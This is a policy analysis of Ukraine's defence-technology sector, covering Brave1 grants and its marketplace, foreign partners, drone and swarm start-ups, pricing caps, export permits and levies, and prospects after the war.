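Brave1 and the armed forces draw up a list of technologies they want, which had 53 priorities in 2026. A developer with a suitable idea can apply for UAH 500,000 to 8 million, depending on how close the product is to being ready. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* that the programme covers every stage of development, starting with checking that the concept works.

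A finished product can go on sale on Brave1 Market, an online shop where military units order equipment directly. Fedorov called it "the Amazon for the military" in Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military*, and said soldiers often didn't know a solution to their problem already existed. Units can order with points they earn for confirmed hits. This gives developers fast and fairly reliable feedback, because a crew has little reason to spend its points on a drone that failed last month. The points system probably favours products that score hits directly over those that help others score them, such as software for analysing intercepted calls.

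Since 2023 Brave1 has awarded more than 1,000 grants worth UAH 6.2 billion (roughly $145 million), according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Brave1 вже профінансував українські defense-розробки на 6,2 млрд грн*. The main programme awarded 977 of them, averaging about UAH 2.4 million ($55,000), which might pay for a prototype but not a factory. Another 34 projects received UAH 3.7 billion, or 60% of the money, through competitions for specific products, including cruise and ballistic missiles, air defence missiles, autonomy and explosives. The other 20 grants, worth UAH 145 million, went to missiles and AI. Brave1 doesn't separate AI from the other items, so AI's share of the total is unknown.

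Much of the biggest spending is on hardware, which weakens Kiro's case for Brave1 as a driver of the war of algorithms. At a 2026 event, Brave1 announced UAH 620 million in state money for six makers of explosives, more than four times the special grants for missiles and AI, according to *One billion for explosives, low-cost missiles, and agreements with Airbus and Saab*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The sums suggest that the government considers hardware a serious bottleneck, but they don't show whether hardware or software has more military value, because explosives plants cost more than programmers.

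Orders probably support more companies than grants do. Компьютерное Обозрение reported that by December 2025, eight months after the market opened, units had ordered equipment worth UAH 10 billion through it. That is more than Brave1 has given out in grants in over three years. An earlier count of 148,000 items for UAH 8.5 billion gives an average of about UAH 57,000, or $1,300, per item. This is closer to the price of a drone than of a software licence, so soldiers seem to buy AI mostly as part of a machine.

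ArmyInform's *Accounting Chamber* (2025) reports that state auditors concluded the grants speed up development, although its source for this is Fedorov, whose ministry coordinated the programme. Faster development is a benefit, but it doesn't show how many of the funded weapons worked.

### The foreign companies in the column

Censor.NET's summary lists Palantir, Rheinmetall, Baykar and Shield AI as "partners and investors" without identifying which are partners and which are investors. The four companies have quite different roles, and only two are known in Ukraine mainly for software or autonomy.

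Palantir supplies the software that runs Brave1 Dataroom, the platform where Ukrainian developers train models, and software that supports battle planning. Shield AI supplies the V-BAT, the reconnaissance drone that photographed a parked car for a strike drone in the trial described earlier, and takes part in tests. Rheinmetall formed a joint venture with Ukraine's state arms group in 2023 to repair armoured vehicles, and later announced plans for an ammunition plant. Baykar began building a drone factory near Kyiv in February 2024. Rheinmetall and Baykar are making industrial investments, but these are weak evidence that Ukraine's algorithms are what attracts foreign companies.

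Kiro could have chosen better examples. UNITED24 Media reported that the German drone maker Quantum Systems opened an office in Ukraine and bought a stake in Frontline, a Ukrainian defence company. In 2026 Airbus and Saab signed agreements under Brave Prime, which is meant to bring large arms companies into Ukraine's defence innovation. The ministry doesn't say what either company will do or pay, so it is too early to call them investors.

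### Two Ukrainian companies

The Fourth Law sells the TFL-1 guidance module and a complete drone that uses it. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, earlier co-founded Petcube, which makes pet cameras. The Fourth Law has outside investors but does not seem to have published the amount they invested. At roughly $70 a module, it would have to sell about 214,000 modules to bring in $15 million.

Swarmer raised that much from Ukrainian and American funds in one round in September 2025. UNITED24 Media calls it the largest single investment ever disclosed in Ukrainian defence technology. The round equals about a quarter of that year's disclosed venture capital. Helsing's share of the Munich total is almost 50 times as large as Swarmer's round.

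Swarmer writes software for drone swarms. Such software generally divides one operator's task among several drones. If three drones are to attack three vehicles, it can assign each drone the vehicle it can reach soonest, and reassign a target when a drone is lost. But the drones have to exchange information to coordinate, so jamming can disrupt a swarm in a way it cannot disrupt a single drone that has already locked on to its target. The Kyiv School of Economics' report on Ukraine's drone industry describes drones with "swarm intelligence" as already in the field and names both companies as examples, but it gives no hit rates or numbers for swarms.

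### Specialists, computing power and parts

Kiro's claim that specialists are scarce is plausible, because more than 200 companies, the armed forces, the Defence Ministry's AI centre and employers abroad compete for the same engineers. However, nobody seems to have published a count of unfilled jobs.

Ukraine's pricing rules make it harder to pay programmers. Laichter (2026), in *Why Ukraine's fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*, reports that manufacturers may earn a profit of up to 25% of production costs on drones they sell to the state. For a drone that costs $400 to make, the maximum profit is $100. Software that doubled the drone's hit rate would be worth far more than that to the army, but copying it onto each drone adds almost nothing to production costs, so the rule gives companies little reward for writing it. A company would do better if officials let it count programmers'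 salaries as production costs. TAF Industries, a large drone maker, says the 25% cap limits how much it can reinvest in new technology.

The shortage should matter less for last-mile guidance, which runs on small models, than for more ambitious projects. A system that advises commanders along the whole front, as Tsvok wants, needs much larger models, more computers and people who know how to test it. Ukraine trains none of the world's leading language models, so it must download one or depend on a foreign supplier. Downloading is safer, because nobody can switch off a copy the army already has.

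Small companies also lack money to hire ahead of orders. In April 2026 the European Union gave 41 Ukrainian technology companies €20 million, or just under €500,000 each. *Commission boosts support to Ukrainian deep tech innovators* (European Innovation Council, 2026) lists limited access to capital among their main problems.

China remains a major supplier of parts. The Kyiv School of Economics cites a survey in which 38% of makers of drones, jammers and similar systems got more than half their components from Ukraine or the West. The other 62% therefore got at least half from other countries, presumably mostly China. In March 2025 Vyriy Drone presented 1,000 drones built entirely from Ukrainian components, against a national capacity of up to 10 million drones a year. Even a Ukrainian circuit board may carry a foreign chip, and processors will be the hardest part to replace. An embargo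 on processors would disrupt AI guidance before it disrupted the supply of airframes, since a pilot can fly a drone without a guidance computer.

### Can the companies sell abroad?

Under the ordinary procedure, the defence and foreign ministries, two intelligence agencies and the security service must all approve an export application. A commission under the National Security and Defence Council then makes the final decision. According to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026), the commission resumed work in February 2026 after a long pause, then stopped again for more than a month in the summer because its chairman left when the council's secretary changed.

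On 1 July the government launched what officials called a "transparent mechanism" for arms sales to partner countries, according to Euronews' *Ukraine launches 'transparent mechanism' allowing partner countries to buy weapons, Kyiv says* (2026). The state export control service can issue a permit without the commission if every agency agrees and the product isn't critical to Ukraine's defence. This fast track is supposed to take up to 30 days instead of 90, but only for countries that have signed a "Drone Deal" with Ukraine, according to the security council (РНБО) guide *Як отримати дозвіл на експорт товарів військового призначення за процедурою Fast Track?*

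The fast track produced no permits in its first three months. Laichter explains that the government had not finished the list of products too critical to export or the list of eligible countries, so manufacturers didn't know what they could sell or to whom.

The slower procedure does work. By 10 October the commission had processed more than 400 applications since February and approved over 90%, and 18 companies had permission to sell finished weapons, according to Ukrinform's *РНБО: 18 українських компаній вже отримали дозволи для продажу озброєння за кордон* (2026). Ukraine therefore no longer bans arms exports, but 18 companies are few compared with the 2,300 manufacturers in Brave1. A permit also doesn't guarantee a sale, and the council gave no value for the contracts.

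The July rules also set a charge of 20% on exports of finished products and 30% on components. An industry association gave Laichter the example of a sensor that costs $120 to make in Ukraine, while a competing Chinese one sells for $150. If the Ukrainian maker matched that price, the 30% charge would take $45 and leave it $15 short of its costs. It would have to sell the sensor for $171 to break even.

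For finished drones, the effect of the 20% charge depends on the price the buyer pays. A drone that costs $100 to make sells to the Ukrainian state for at most $125. If an exporter sold it abroad at that price, the charge would take $25, the entire profit. Rich countries pay much more. A Ukrainian unit contracted to buy FPV drones for about $513 each in June, while the Pentagon set a price of $4,500 for a drone with similar key specifications. The charge on that sale would be $900, leaving $3,600. The American version would cost more to build, partly because American law restricts Chinese parts in military drones, but there would still be plenty of room for profit.

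The charge could be highest for the products that matter most to Kiro's argument. If officials treat a guidance module as a component, its maker pays 30%, or $21 on a $70 module. A foreign drone maker with its own engineers might then write the software itself.

The government's caution about exports has a military reason. Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said in September that supplies in the first half of 2026 had covered only 15–20% of the army's needs, LB.ua reported. Manufacturers reply that they can make more weapons than Kyiv can afford to buy. Both can be right, because the shortage is partly one of money. In that case, using idle capacity for exports would not reduce supplies to the front, and the profits could pay for more production at home. The argument is weaker for products that need scarce foreign chips, because exports may use chips needed for Ukraine's own weapons.

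### After the war

Kiro's forecast is partly true by definition. Ukraine will have an unusually large stock of combat-tested products whenever the war ends, because almost nobody else has been testing products in combat at this scale. The forecast matters only if, several years later, armies still want those products and Ukrainian companies still develop them.

Foreign demand is strong for now. Gulf states threatened by Iran could be among the first to buy Ukrainian air defence technology in quantity (Adamowski, 2026, *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up*). In November two Ukrainian companies won NATO tenders, a first for the country (Safronov, 2026, *Two Ukrainian Companies Win NATO Tenders for the First Time*). Germany wants access to Delta, and Britain wants access to Avengers Labs. Buyers will also value engineers who have spent years responding to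 Russian countermeasures, and that experience should stay useful longer than any particular model.

The footage will age faster. If it loses half its value every six months, as assumed earlier, Ukraine's archive would be worth a quarter as much a year after the fighting stopped, and a sixteenth as much after two years. That rate is too pessimistic for pictures of tanks, but it may be about right for drones and jamming. Ukraine would probably keep a large army and go on training against the Russian threat. Exercises can reveal many faults, but they can't easily reproduce an enemy who tries every day to defeat Ukraine's software.

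Peace would end battlefield testing for Russia at the same time as for Ukraine, so Ukraine would not necessarily lose its lead over Russia. Its lead over other countries is at greater risk, because American, German and British companies have more capital and are learning what works through the agreements that now bring Ukraine money.

Ukraine could also keep its inventors but lose the industry. On 22 November Ukraine and Britain signed agreements to make Ukrainian mid-range and long-range strike drones jointly, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Deep-Strike Drones to Be Manufactured in the UK* (2026) says British factories will produce them for Ukraine's forces. This works well in wartime because Russia cannot bomb a factory in Britain without attacking a NATO country. But after the war, the factories, their trained workers and some of the know-how will be in Britain. A foreign buyer such as Quantum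 Systems might keep a start-up's engineers in Kyiv and give them capital they could not raise at home, or it might move the best of them to Munich.

Peace would also reduce the orders these companies depend on. Ukraine's army is by far their largest customer, and no foreign army is losing hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Companies that already have foreign contracts could survive the drop in orders, because armies usually keep buying updates and spare parts for years after training crews on a system. Companies still waiting for a fast-track permit may have to sell themselves to a competitor or return to making civilian products.
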